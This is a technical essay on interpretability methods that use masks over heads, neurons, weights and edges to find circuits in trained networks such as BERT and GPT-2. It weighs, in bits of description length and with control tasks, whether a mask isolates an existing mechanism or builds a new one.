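No published experiment seems to have applied head, neuron and weight masks to the same random network. Cao and colleagues had nearly everything they needed to do this, but they varied the granularity only on trained BERT. In existing studies, weight masks turned fully random networks into good classifiers and fair translators, while neuron masks on a reset BERT did little better than a small probe. These results fit the view that weight masks can build far more than neuron masks, but the studies also differ in task, architecture, search method and which parts were trained, so we can't attribute the whole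 difference to granularity.

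## Experiments with masks that give trained networks new tasks

When a mask makes a trained network perform a task, the network may have had the skill already, or the mask may have built it from features the network learned in training. Varying how finely the mask can select weights can help show which is more likely. Cao and colleagues did this on trained BERT, keeping the tasks and kind of search the same and changing only the block of weights that each mask bit controls.

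### Accuracy against bits in BERT

The nine block sizes give the following counts, if BERT has 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights, as Cao and colleagues describe it.

| Block, rows × columns | Bits per matrix | Bits in all |
|---|---|---|
| 768 × 768 (whole matrix) | 1 | 72 |
| 768 × 192 | 4 | 288 |
| 768 × 24 | 32 | 2,304 |
| 768 × 6 | 128 | 9,216 |
| 768 × 1 (neuron) | 768 | 55,296 |
| 192 × 1 | 3,072 | 221,184 |
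| 24 × 1 | 24,576 | 1,769,472 |
| 6 × 1 | 98,304 | 7,077,888 |
| 1 × 1 (weight) | 589,824 | 42,467,328 |

In fact, only the four attention matrices in each of BERT's 12 layers are this size. The two MLP matrices in each layer are four times as large, so the 72 matrices hold 84.9 million weights. If the search cut the MLP matrices into blocks of the same sizes, all the counts would double. This hardly affects the comparison, because the counts in the table differ by a factor of almost 600,000.

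Cao and colleagues also varied the size of the MLP probe by narrowing its hidden layer from 768 dimensions to as few as one. The masks were more accurate than the probe at any given number of bits. For tagging and parsing, they reached high accuracy with only 72 bits, while the probe's accuracy dropped sharply when it shrank to about 20,000 bits. That figure must be based on one bit per trained number, because at 32 bits each, even the narrowest probe's 1,536 numbers would take 49,152 bits. At 32 bits per number, the drop would come at about 640,000 bits.

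If accuracy barely rises between 72 bits and 42 million, the extra choices add little. Since 72 bits are far too few to describe a parser, the skill must then come from somewhere other than the mask. A steep rise among the finest masks would be harder to interpret. The mask might be building the skill, or it might be isolating an existing mechanism whose weights are scattered among unrelated ones, which a coarse mask can't separate. Repeating the sweep on a reset network would help distinguish these two explanations.

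Cao and colleagues show the sweep as a plot and give exact scores only for neuron masks, so "high accuracy" at 72 bits is their description. The bit counts also leave out the trained classifier, which in parsing does part of the task itself by scoring how likely one word in each pair is to depend on the other. But the classifier can't account for the whole result, because the MLP probe used the same classifier on unmasked BERT and scored 76.65, about ten points below the neuron mask.

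A mask could gain those ten points without building a parser. The classifier's only input is BERT's last layer, and later layers may obscure grammatical information that earlier layers computed. Switching off a few late matrices, which a 72-bit mask can do, would then expose that information to the classifier. Cao and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the surviving weights for tagging were mainly in earlier layers.

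Finding names may need more detailed choices about what to keep. Cao and colleagues make their claim about 72 bits only for tagging and parsing. When they raised the penalty for keeping weights from 1 to 25, the neuron masks lost 2.7 points on tagging and 3.7 on parsing, but 15.7 on finding names.

### Weight masks in place of fine-tuning

Other researchers have used weight masks to teach networks new tasks with little extra storage, since a mask takes one bit per weight and a fine-tuned copy usually takes 32. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) started from image classifiers trained on ImageNet and learned a separate mask for each new set of pictures. Every weight starts switched on, and a new output layer trains along with the mask. The table gives the error rates for ResNet-50, in per cent.

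| Pictures | New output layer only | Mask, trained network | Fine-tuning | Mask, random network | Share of trained weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 classes | 29.97 | 18.41 | 17.17 | 66.24 | 12.21% |
| Cars, 196 classes | 47.20 | 10.38 | 8.17 | 77.79 | 15.65% |
| Flowers, 102 classes | 14.01 | 5.23 | 3.44 | 71.17 | 4.48% |
| Paintings, 195 artists | 44.40 | 28.67 | 24.40 | 64.74 | 30.47% |
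| Sketches, 250 classes | 49.14 | 20.09 | 19.22 | 43.75 | 23.04% |

Masking the trained network closed most of the performance gap between training only a new output layer and fine-tuning the full network. On an older network, VGG-16, masks did slightly better than fine-tuning on four of the five datasets. Masking can also work when the new task is far from the old one. On small photographs of house numbers, a masked ImageNet network reached 97.24% accuracy, slightly above the 96.63% that Mallya and colleagues quote for a network trained from scratch. In earlier work, a new output layer on frozen ImageNet features reached only 43.54%.

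The same procedure did much worse on a random ResNet-50, so most of the success depends on what the network had learned. Sketches are a partial exception, because the masked random network made fewer errors on them than the trained network with a new output layer. Masking random weights therefore produced more useful features for sketches than the ImageNet-trained network provided without a mask.

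The random column probably understates what a mask can build. Mallya and colleagues' masks reached 28.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a random ResNet-50. Ramanujan and colleagues later reached 68.6% with a better search and different random weights. Some of the datasets are also very small. The flower set, for example, has 2,040 training pictures, and Mallya and colleagues point out that ordinary training from scratch does poorly on so few.

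In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) applied weight masks to BERT and two related models. They drew the output layer's weights at random and masked those too, so the mask was the only thing they fitted to the task. They didn't mask the embeddings or BERT's first two layers, which left about 71 million mask bits.

On all eleven tasks, masked BERT scored within 0.7 points of fine-tuned BERT. It reached 93.2% against 93.3% at telling positive from negative film reviews, and 80.3% against 80.9% at choosing how a described scene continues. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, had the largest shortfall, scoring 69.2% with a mask and 78.2% with fine-tuning at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The dataset for that task has only about 2,500 training examples.

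Such masks can succeed by removing very few weights. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, also masked BERT, but trained the output layer too. On the same task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, zeroing 1.0% of the weights gave 68.8% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for fine-tuning. On recognising paraphrases, zeroing 1.3% gave an F1 of 91.3, compared with 90.7 for fine-tuning. On a much larger dataset for the first kind of task, the masks zeroed 12.9% and scored almost three points below fine-tuning.

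A mask that removes only 1% of the weights still takes millions of bits to describe, far more than 2,500 yes-or-no labels can supply. Most of those bits must therefore come from something else, such as chance events during the search.

### New computation or old features

Radiya-Dixit and Wang ran two controls on the paraphrase task. In the first, they trained only the output layer. This failed because the model answered "paraphrase" for every pair of sentences, which gives an F1 of 81.2. In the second, they shuffled BERT's weights before learning a mask. The masked network also scored 81.2, presumably by giving the same answer for every pair. They conclude that good masks exist only for pretrained weights.

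The second control doesn't establish so general a conclusion, because the search may have failed. It was very sensitive to its settings, and a learning rate ten times lower cut the trained network's score from 91.3 to 82.0. The masked random transformers that learned to translate also count against the conclusion. The control does support a narrower claim, that pretraining makes good masks much easier to find.

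The first control is also incomplete, because an output layer reads one vector from the end of the network, while the information about paraphrases may be at other token positions or in earlier layers. Training classifiers on every layer of unmasked BERT would better test whether the model already had the skill.

The location of the removed weights gives some evidence that masks reuse old features. For birds and flowers, Mallya and colleagues' masks left the early layers of VGG-16, which detect simple visual features, almost intact and removed weights mostly from later layers. Paintings look less like ImageNet photographs, and the masks for paintings changed the early layers too. The masks also removed more weights on tasks where a new output layer alone did badly. In BERT, however, Radiya-Dixit and Wang's masks removed a larger share of the weights from the early layers than from the late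 ones.

In other respects, masking behaves like ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues plotted the vectors that BERT's last layer produces for film reviews. Positive and negative reviews were mixed together before masking and almost separate afterwards, much as after fine-tuning. They also moved all the weights in a straight line from their fine-tuned values to their masked ones, and accuracy stayed high throughout. A mask learned on one set of film reviews reached 84.79% accuracy on another, close to fine-tuning's 85.25%, so it captured more than the quirks of its training data.

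The masks also do more than remove weights that contribute nothing. For the task that needed 1.0%, the weights that Radiya-Dixit and Wang's mask removed had an average size of 0.036, whereas the smallest 1% averaged 0.0002. Zhao and colleagues found that different random starts gave different masks with similar performance. We would expect the masks to agree more if the network contained a single mechanism for the task and success depended on isolating it.

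A mask can reuse learned features and still build a new computation. Mallya and colleagues give the example of a neuron with incoming weights 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and 1, which a mask can change to 0, 0.9, −0.5 and 0. The neuron's inputs are still features that the network learned, but it now combines them differently. If nothing in the base network computed that combination, the mask has built it. Weight masks on trained networks probably do a good deal of this, but none of these experiments measures how much, because each compares final scores rather than the computations that produce them.

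### Coarser masks on similar tasks

We can roughly compare neuron and weight masks because Cao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used the same version of BERT and the same collection of names. On names, the neuron mask with its trained classifier scored 5.7 points below fine-tuning. The weight mask scored only 0.1 points below, even though its classifier was random and masked rather than trained. On tagging, the neuron mask scored 2.3 points below fine-tuning and the weight mask matched fine-tuning, but the two studies used different tagging datasets.

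These gaps are in the direction we would expect if weight masks can build more. But Cao and colleagues penalised every weight they kept and Zhao and colleagues did not, so some of the 5.7 points may be due to a sparser mask. The two groups also scored names on different parts of the dataset.

The closest comparison for heads is that Nguyen and colleagues improved a model's arithmetic by removing a few heads, but the model could already do some arithmetic. Weight masks, by contrast, took BERT from giving the same answer to every paraphrase question to roughly the level of fine-tuning. A fairer test would learn head masks for Zhao and colleagues' eleven tasks. BERT has 144 heads, so with the output layer frozen at random values, any success would have to come from 144 bits of mask and what BERT had already learned.

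### Masks for one part of a known task

Researchers have a better idea of what there is to find in small networks trained on arithmetic. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks on several operations, then learned a mask over individual weights for just one operation. They used only zeros and ones in the mask because multiplying weights by arbitrary amounts could change the function the network performs. Deleting weights can also change the function, as it did in the five-neuron network, where removing the −1 weight turned a detector into a counter.

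One of their networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), with an extra input that specified the operation. The mask for multiplication kept 3.8 times as many weights as the mask for addition. When they applied the addition mask and set the operation input to multiplication, the feedforward version tended to add, while an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers.

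Csordás and colleagues' main control is to invert the mask, removing exactly the weights it had kept. They tested this on networks that add two separate pairs of numbers. With the weights for the first pair removed, the LSTM got 2% of the first sums and 100% of the second sums right. The feedforward network got 20% and 94%. The weights for the two sums were therefore largely separate, and they conclude that the networks learned addition twice instead of reusing one adder.

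The control is less informative about whether the mask built its adder. Each pair has its own input units, so any mask that adds the first pair must keep weights attached to that pair's units. Removing those weights would damage the first sum even if the mask had built its own adder from spare weights. The high score on the second sum does rule out an adder that used weights essential to that sum.

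Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, used neuron masks to look for single steps of a calculation, where a neuron is again one column of a weight matrix. They mask one attention or MLP layer at a time. The search rewards masks that make the layer's outputs similar for inputs where the step has the same result and different for inputs where it doesn't. To score a mask, they take one example output for each possible result and assign every new output to the nearest example. This avoids a trained classifier, which could learn the step on its own.

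They tried this on a one-layer transformer that had learned to compute a² − b² modulo 113. The model could have done this by squaring both numbers and subtracting, or by multiplying a + b by a − b. The masks for the two squares scored 99%, while the searches for a + b and a − b kept no neurons. Removing the neurons for a² cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 0.8%. But those neurons held 53.3% of the layer's weights, and removing any half of the layer might do similar damage.

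Another model, trained on a² + b, never needs b², so it directly tests whether a mask can build a computation the model didn't need. The mask for b² scored 54.9%. A layer that only identified b would score 50%, because two numbers share each square and one of them serves as the example. Ordinary probes, trained on the model's internal state, recovered b² perfectly, which wrongly suggested that the model computed it.

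The neuron mask seems to have had enough bits. If the attention layer's four matrices have 128 columns each, the mask had 512 bits, and about 301 are enough to specify any pairing of the 112 nonzero numbers. Either no choice of neurons in that layer squares b, or the search failed to find one, perhaps because of the penalty on kept neurons. This is one failed attempt in a very small model, but it is consistent with the proofs that neuron masks use their bits poorly.

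Lepori and colleagues also searched GPT-2 Small for a circuit, here a set of neurons, that tracks whether a subject is singular or plural, as the model must in "The keys to the cabinet are". In the attention part of layer 6, removing the circuit made the model much worse at choosing the right verb form, while removing five random sets of neurons of the same size from outside the circuit did no harm. The effect also held for sentences with an extra distracting noun. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, they found no circuit for this task.

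Masks could separate singular from plural subjects in most of GPT-2 Small's attention layers, but removing the neurons had the clearest effect in layer 6. In the other layers, the mask may have exposed or built a distinction that the model hardly uses, or the rest of the model may have compensated. A mask can probably construct a two-way distinction like singular versus plural more easily than a square modulo 113.

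## Circuits found in language models at each granularity

Researchers call the task with Mary and John indirect object identification, or IOI. Each prompt introduces two people, repeats one of them as the giver and stops just before the recipient's name. DiscoGP is the most useful circuit search here because Yu and colleagues ran it on IOI in the same model at several granularities.

### From 96 bits to 11 million

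The table gives the results for IOI in GPT-2 Small. The head-level row comes from the first version of the paper (Yu and colleagues, 2024), and the other rows also appear in the revised version, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025). Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the masked network scores the right name above the wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. Removed units output zero.

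| What the mask covers | Share kept | Accuracy | Mask description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 83.9% | 99.2% | 96 bits |
| Edges | 2.97% | 100% | 6,260 bits |
| Weights | 1.87% | 98.4% | 11.4 million bits |
| Weights and edges together | 1.79% of weights, 2.03% of edges | 100% | 11.0 million bits |

The first length assumes the mask kept 131 of 156 heads and MLP layers. It would be about 370 bits if the mask had a separate bit for each head's query, key, value and output parts. The edge mask kept about 965 of 32,491 edges, and the weight mask kept about 1.6 million weights.

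GPT-2 Small does this task almost perfectly with nothing removed, and the mask that keeps everything takes no bits to describe. The bits in the table therefore specify only what to delete, not the behaviour itself, but they still measure how much freedom each search had to build something else.

The 2024 experiments used 1,280 prompts for each evaluation. Each prompt has two possible answers, so the answers contain at most 1,280 bits. A head mask has 96 bits, far too few to store them, while the edge mask is about five times as long as the answers and the weight mask almost 9,000 times as long. The rule behind the answers, "Pick the name that appears only once", takes 288 bits as plain text, although the reader must already know what a name is. An edge mask could hold that text many times over. A head mask is too short to hold it, but might need only a few bits to assemble the rule if the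 network already had parts that find and copy names.

The prompts also allow a simpler rule, because the right answer is the second name in the sentence in all 15 templates that Yu and colleagues list. A mask that built "repeat the second name" would score 100% without tracking who gives and who receives. Bhaskar and colleagues used 30 templates that include both orders, which rules this shortcut out. Haider and colleagues also used both orders when they reran DiscoGP, and its joint mask still got 93.1% right, so the shortcut can't be the only way such masks succeed.

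In that second run, Haider and colleagues also compared the masked and original networks' probabilities over the whole vocabulary using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence was 6.69 for DiscoGP, 0.17 for Bhaskar and colleagues' edge masks and 0.47 for Haider and colleagues' own method, although DiscoGP put the right name further above the wrong one than either of the others did. DiscoGP's search rewards only the right answer to the task, and Yu and colleagues argue that a circuit needn't preserve anything else. So a mask could isolate the original mechanism, delete everything around it and still produce a large divergence. But the more the outputs differ, the less we can learn from accuracy alone about how the original network chose its answer.

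Yu and colleagues also inverted each mask, which removes the circuit and restores the rest. In the 2025 version, accuracy on IOI then fell to 57.5% for the weight mask, 49.9% for the edge mask and 49.2% for the joint mask. (The 2024 version gives 50.0% for weights and 57.5% for edges.) This shows that the network can't do the task without the units in the circuit. However, DiscoGP's training objective rewards circuits whose removal reduces the network to guessing. With 1.6 million weights to choose, a search could break the original mechanism and build a different one from the same weights.

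### Facts that the mask has not seen

One rule solves every IOI prompt, so a good score on new prompts doesn't show whether the mask found that rule in the network or built it. Facts are different, because knowing one country's capital doesn't help with another's. Yu and colleagues learned masks for 12 kinds of fact, including capitals, native languages and manufacturers. They used only prompts that GPT-2 Small answers correctly, so the full network would score 100% on both the training and the test prompts.

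Averaged over the 12 kinds of fact, the edge masks scored 90.5% on training prompts and 72.3% on test prompts, and the weight masks scored 91.9% and 72.7%. At the average densities, a weight mask takes about 2,500 times as many bits to describe as an edge mask, yet the drop from training to test is almost the same, at 19 points for the weight masks and 18 for the edge masks.

If the masks had used their spare bits to store training answers, we would expect a much larger drop for the weight masks. A simpler explanation is that both searches deleted whatever wasn't needed for the training prompts, including parts of the network that help recall other facts. Yu and colleagues similarly attribute the drop to factual knowledge being dispersed across a network. These results are good evidence that a longer mask doesn't necessarily memorise more, at least when the network already knows the answers.

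### Few weights in nearly every component

The weight mask for IOI removed more than 98% of the weights but left 93.6% of the heads and MLP layers in use. This is roughly what we should expect, because if the surviving weights were spread evenly, each head would keep about 3,700 of its 196,608 weights, and each MLP neuron would keep about 29 of its 1,536. The mask emptied about ten components completely, which would almost never happen by chance, so the search did clear some parts of the network, but very few.

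Haider and colleagues found the same pattern at the neuron level. When they ran DiscoGP on IOI, the joint mask left all 3,072 hidden neurons active in every MLP layer, because a neuron drops out only when the mask cuts all its incoming weights. Unlike the training of weight-sparse transformers, ordinary training gives a network no reason to concentrate a computation in a few weights per neuron.

A circuit with 1.87% of the weights can therefore be harder to interpret than one with 20% of the heads. A head that has lost nearly all its weights may also no longer attend to the same tokens or copy the same information, so the mask may have built a new mechanism instead of finding an existing one. We could check this by comparing each surviving component's output before and after masking, but the published results for DiscoGP cover only the final output and the effect of removing the circuit.

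Haider and colleagues' own masks are in between, with 55,465 gates on GPT-2 Small that cover whole attention and MLP layers, heads, and single neurons in both kinds of layer. Their IOI circuit kept 34 of the 144 heads and 26% of the hidden MLP neurons, and it chose the right name in 95.8% of the test prompts. Based on their counts for each layer, describing the mask takes about 23,000 bits, although the search used only 200 training prompts. About 18,000 of those bits specify which hidden MLP neurons to keep. The mask kept about half of these neurons in five of the six MLP layers that remain in the circuit, and a subset takes the most bits to specify when it is half of the full set.

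We can't tell whether other neurons would also have worked. Haider and colleagues repeated the IOI search five times on Llama 3.2-1B, a larger model, with different random starts. The searches selected nearly the same heads and similar numbers of units in each layer. This is encouraging evidence that the choice of heads is stable, but Haider and colleagues don't report whether the searches selected the same neurons.

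Searches at different granularities also find different circuits for IOI in GPT-2 Small. When Yu and colleagues masked only edges, all 12 MLP layers stayed in the circuit. That circuit had more heads in the lower layers, and fewer in the middle and upper ones, than the circuit earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Haider and colleagues' circuit drops six of the 12 MLP layers and every head in six of the 12 attention layers. When Haider and colleagues ran Bhaskar and colleagues' method, it kept 82 heads and every MLP layer.

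These circuits all do the task well, so a high score doesn't identify a unique set of components. The studies also used different ablation values and training objectives, so it's hard to attribute the differences between the circuits to granularity. For example, Haider and colleagues reward a margin between the right and wrong names, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues only require the circuit to match the full network.

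### Shared edges and shared weights

If masks isolate existing mechanisms, we might expect related tasks to share parts. Yu and colleagues compared their joint masks for several kinds of grammatical agreement. In two tasks, a word like "herself" must match a person in gender or number. In the others, a word like "this" or "these" must match the noun after it, as in "this sketch". Variants of this task use irregular nouns, an extra adjective or both.

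The masks for gender and number had 18.3% of their edges in common but only 0.9% of their weights, as a share of all units in either mask. Yu and colleagues suggest that edges guide the function of a task while weights store the information it requires. The gender and number prompts have similar sentence patterns, which would explain the shared edges, but require different information about the words.

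Before accepting this, we need to know how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random masks that keep a and b of n units share a·b/n units on average. The published overlaps give only a + b, but a·b is largest for a given total when a and b are equal, so assuming they are equal gives an upper limit on the average overlap of random masks.

| Pair of tasks | Edges shared | By chance, at most | Weights shared | By chance, at most |
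|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and number | 266 | 23 | 17,693 | 11,300 |
| Gender and "this sketch" | 251 | 29 | 8,020 | 280 |
| Number and "this sketch" | 277 | 30 | 14,816 | 5,300 |
| "This sketch" and irregular nouns | 317 | 26 | 69,364 | 7,000 |
| "This sketch" and extra adjective | 332 | 35 | 74,782 | 7,400 |
| "This sketch" and both changes | 323 | 34 | 96,727 | 8,400 |

The edge overlap is about 9 to 12 times the chance level for every pair, including pairs that are not closely related. The weight overlap is also at least 10 times the chance level for the variants of "this sketch", but it may be only 1.6 times the chance level for gender and number. Sharing many edges but few weights is therefore largely specific to gender and number. For the other pairs, the raw percentages exaggerate the difference between edge and weight overlap because the masks keep a smaller share of the weights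 than of the edges.

Even this comparison is unreliable, because the first three weight counts are inconsistent. The second row implies that the gender mask has fewer than 300,000 weights, and the third that the number mask has at most 1.32 million, so together they have fewer than the 1.94 million that the first row implies. If we use the average densities in the 2025 version, random masks for gender and number would share about 18,250 weights, slightly more than the observed 17,693. But those averages may describe different masks, since the overlap counts come from the 2024 version.

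If many different weight masks perform a task equally well, two searches will probably pick different ones, even for the same task. We could then learn nothing from a low overlap in weights about what the weights store. The variants of "this sketch" are evidence against the extreme version of this explanation, because their masks share far more weights than random masks would. But the masks could also share more weights than random ones if every search kept weights in the same regions of the network. Yu and colleagues found that the surviving attention weights were mainly in the lower layers. If two masks drew all their weights from the same tenth of the network, their chance overlap would be ten times higher than if they drew from the whole network.

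The right baseline would be the overlap between masks from repeated searches on the same task. Yu and colleagues ran each search five times but reported only the average performance, not this overlap.

When Yu and colleagues kept every unit that was in either of two masks, the combined circuit scored between 80% and 100% on each task, where guessing gives 50%. A mechanism built by a mask may depend on certain units being absent. For example, the mask that keeps neurons 2 and 4 in the five-neuron network would fail if another mask restored neuron 3. Yu and colleagues' circuits mostly still worked after such additions, which is slight, indirect evidence that they rely on mechanisms that work alongside the rest of the network. However, the additions were small, and most of the network remained switched off.

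### Sparser circuits in small and large models

Published circuits at other scales show how the description length depends on both the number of units kept and the number available.

| Circuit | Units kept | Description length | Bits per kept unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable binding, LLaMA-13B | 10 of 1,640 components | 85 bits | 8.5 |
| Later year, GPT-2 Small | 68 of 32,491 edges | 700 bits | 10.3 |
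| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 965 of 32,491 edges | 6,260 bits | 6.5 |
| Logical expressions, CodeLlama-13B | about 1,550 of 3,872,820 edges | 19,700 bits | 12.7 |

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B, a language model from Meta, that retrieve a variable's value in simple arithmetic. The prompts contain variables with two-digit values and a sum or difference to compute. The mask selects components, and the researchers replace those components' outputs with values from another prompt instead of deleting everything outside the circuit.

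They set two requirements. If the other prompt has a different value for the variable, the model's answer should change to the other prompt's answer. If the other prompt has a different operation, the answer should stay the same, because retrieving a value doesn't depend on whether the model will add or subtract it. The table shows how often each mask met the requirements on new prompts.

| Components replaced | New value, answer changes | New operation, answer stays | New value, multiplication | New operation, multiplication |
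|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| 10, trained on the first requirement only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| 10, trained on both requirements | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

The training set had 90 examples, and only the first digit of each answer counted. Those digits hold about 285 bits, so an 85-bit mask couldn't have stored them all. The mask also worked for multiplication, which it wasn't trained on. This is good evidence that the selected components carry something that several operations use.

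The two masks have the same description length but select very different parts of the model. With both requirements, the search chose nine heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP layer. With only the first, it chose ten MLP layers, mostly late ones. Davies and colleagues suggest that those layers write the finished answer rather than retrieve the variable. A small mask therefore limits memorisation, but the training objective still determines which mechanism the search finds.

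Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to find the 68-edge circuit for a task in which GPT-2 Small must continue a date range with a later year. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 edges by hand. A search that had built a mechanism from leftover parts would be unlikely to match the manual work so closely. The agreement is weaker evidence if both analyses made the same mistakes, which is possible because both judged importance by replacing activations.

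Bhaskar and colleagues tested their edge masks on models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into small transformers, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The masks recovered these circuits exactly for two programs, one that reverses a list and one that tracks the proportion of a given symbol. However, a compiled model has few components besides those that run its program, so a mask has little else to build with. We therefore can't infer from these results how often an edge mask builds something in a language model trained on many tasks.

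They also learned masks for IOI from 100,000 examples. An edge mask on GPT-2 Small has fewer than 100,000 bits, so it can't have stored the answers one by one, but it could still have built a new mechanism that follows the IOI rule.

Their largest experiment used CodeLlama-13B on expressions that combine "true" and "false" with logical operators. They learned one edge mask for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with worked examples. Each mask kept about 0.04% of the edges and matched the full model's performance. The masks shared 62.7% of the edges in the smaller circuit, whereas two random masks of this size would share fewer than one edge on average. Each circuit also worked well on the other kind of prompt. The edges common to both circuits performed the task well above chance on their own.

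Edge masks in a model with almost four million edges are therefore far from arbitrary. The two searches could still have built the same new mechanism, since they used the same network and task, but they would have had to build it in much the same way for two different styles of prompt.

### Different circuits for one computation

Two circuits can also look different but perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again after other tokens, and must continue with D. They kept the task fixed but drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They ran ACDC three times in each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

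The circuits for different bands contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. These structural differences alone do not show that the model handles rare and common tokens in different ways, because edges specific to one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different edges. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from many interchangeable circuits.

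This conclusion depends on the test used to evaluate the circuits. An edge-level test keeps only the edges that the search selected. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges, so if the search selects one of them, the source-level test keeps all 409. The source-level test therefore evaluates a mask over components, even if the search selected edges.

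In Makou and colleagues' experiments, source-level tests raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. These tests made incomplete circuits look successful and hid that different sets of edges can perform the same task. Published scores for edge circuits are therefore comparable only if the researchers cut the unselected edges during the test.

To check their method, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same search and tests found differences in both structure and function. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are large enough, although on the copying task it could miss advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points. It also doesn't test for differences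 between token positions or inside a component.

When many circuits work equally well, the description length of a mask can overstate how much information a search must supply to find a working one. If one in 1,024 masks of a given size works, the search needs to supply only 10 bits, even if specifying the particular mask it finds takes thousands. The 6,260 bits of an IOI edge mask may mostly record arbitrary choices among equally good circuits. The same could be true of the 11.4 million bits of a weight mask, but nobody has measured what share of such masks work, either in GPT-2 Small or in a reset copy of it.

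## Tests of whether a found circuit was built by the mask

We can check whether a search builds circuits by running it on a task that the base network has no reason to perform. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced such control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to test probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's internal state. To check a probe for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. The network had never learned the random tags, so if the probe predicts them well, it can learn such a mapping by itself. Its success with real parts of speech is then weak evidence about the network.

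If a mask search finds a good circuit for a meaningless control task, it might also have built the circuits it finds for meaningful tasks. Unlike resetting the network, this test keeps the trained weights, so it can show what a mask builds from features the network has learned.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many units.

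Each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, had its own learned mask. A node here is one MLP neuron, one coordinate of a head's query, key or value vector, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The search again penalises every node it keeps, and each removed node outputs its average value over the training text.

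At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 nonzero weights between them. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which type it is, and an attention head carries the type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues have good evidence that at least one of their circuits was already in the model. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and its errors followed the strength of the averaged signal. A mechanism built by the mask would be unlikely to predict the full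 model's errors.

### A nonsense task with thirty nodes

In the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) used two-layer models trained on simple stories to test whether this kind of search can also find circuits that were not there. The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. On two of three tasks, all the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and on the third, two of them did.

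In one task, the model must continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". The prompts use five male and five female names. For the control task, Drori changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. On the real task, a circuit of about 10 nodes reached a similar loss.

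We can estimate how many bits it takes to describe these masks. Drori's narrowest weight-sparse model has 22,528 nodes if its MLP layers are four times as wide as the residual stream, as is usual.

| Circuit | Removed nodes output | Nodes kept | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | zero | about 10 | 123 bits |
| Nonsense words | zero | about 30 | 326 bits |
| Pronouns | their average | about 100 | 921 bits |

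In a model three times as wide, the descriptions would be 13 to 17% longer. The nonsense rule is much shorter. Choosing the two answers from a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens takes 24 bits, and assigning one of them to each of the ten names takes another 10. Even the smallest mask in the table has enough bits for that, so counting bits can't rule out that a mask built either circuit.

The model already distinguishes male from female names, because the pronoun task requires it, so the mask that produced the nonsense circuit only had to connect that distinction to two different words. Some node may even have already favoured "is" slightly after male names, in which case the mask exposed a connection that stronger signals had outweighed. Drori doesn't explain how the circuit works, so we can't tell how much of it the mask built.

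A harder control task would separate these possibilities better. There are 252 ways to assign "is" to five of the ten names and "when" to the other five, and only two of them follow gender. If a search could fit most of the other 250 with about 30 nodes, it would have to be doing more than redirecting a distinction the model already makes. This task would also be closer to Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Comparing circuits of equal size would help too, since Drori gives no score for nonsense circuits of 10 nodes.

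### Nodes that change their function

Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after masking, which the published DiscoGP results do not include. In the full model, one attention head in the second layer attends from the end of the prompt to the name. The pronoun circuit keeps that head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so it can pick out the name without selective attention.

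Masking gave other nodes new meanings. In a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, the prompts look like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the right answer is the pronoun for the first name, here "him". After masking, the value of one node at the last token indicated the gender of the first name, but in the full model that value didn't depend on the first name. A node from a third circuit separated questions from statements only after masking.

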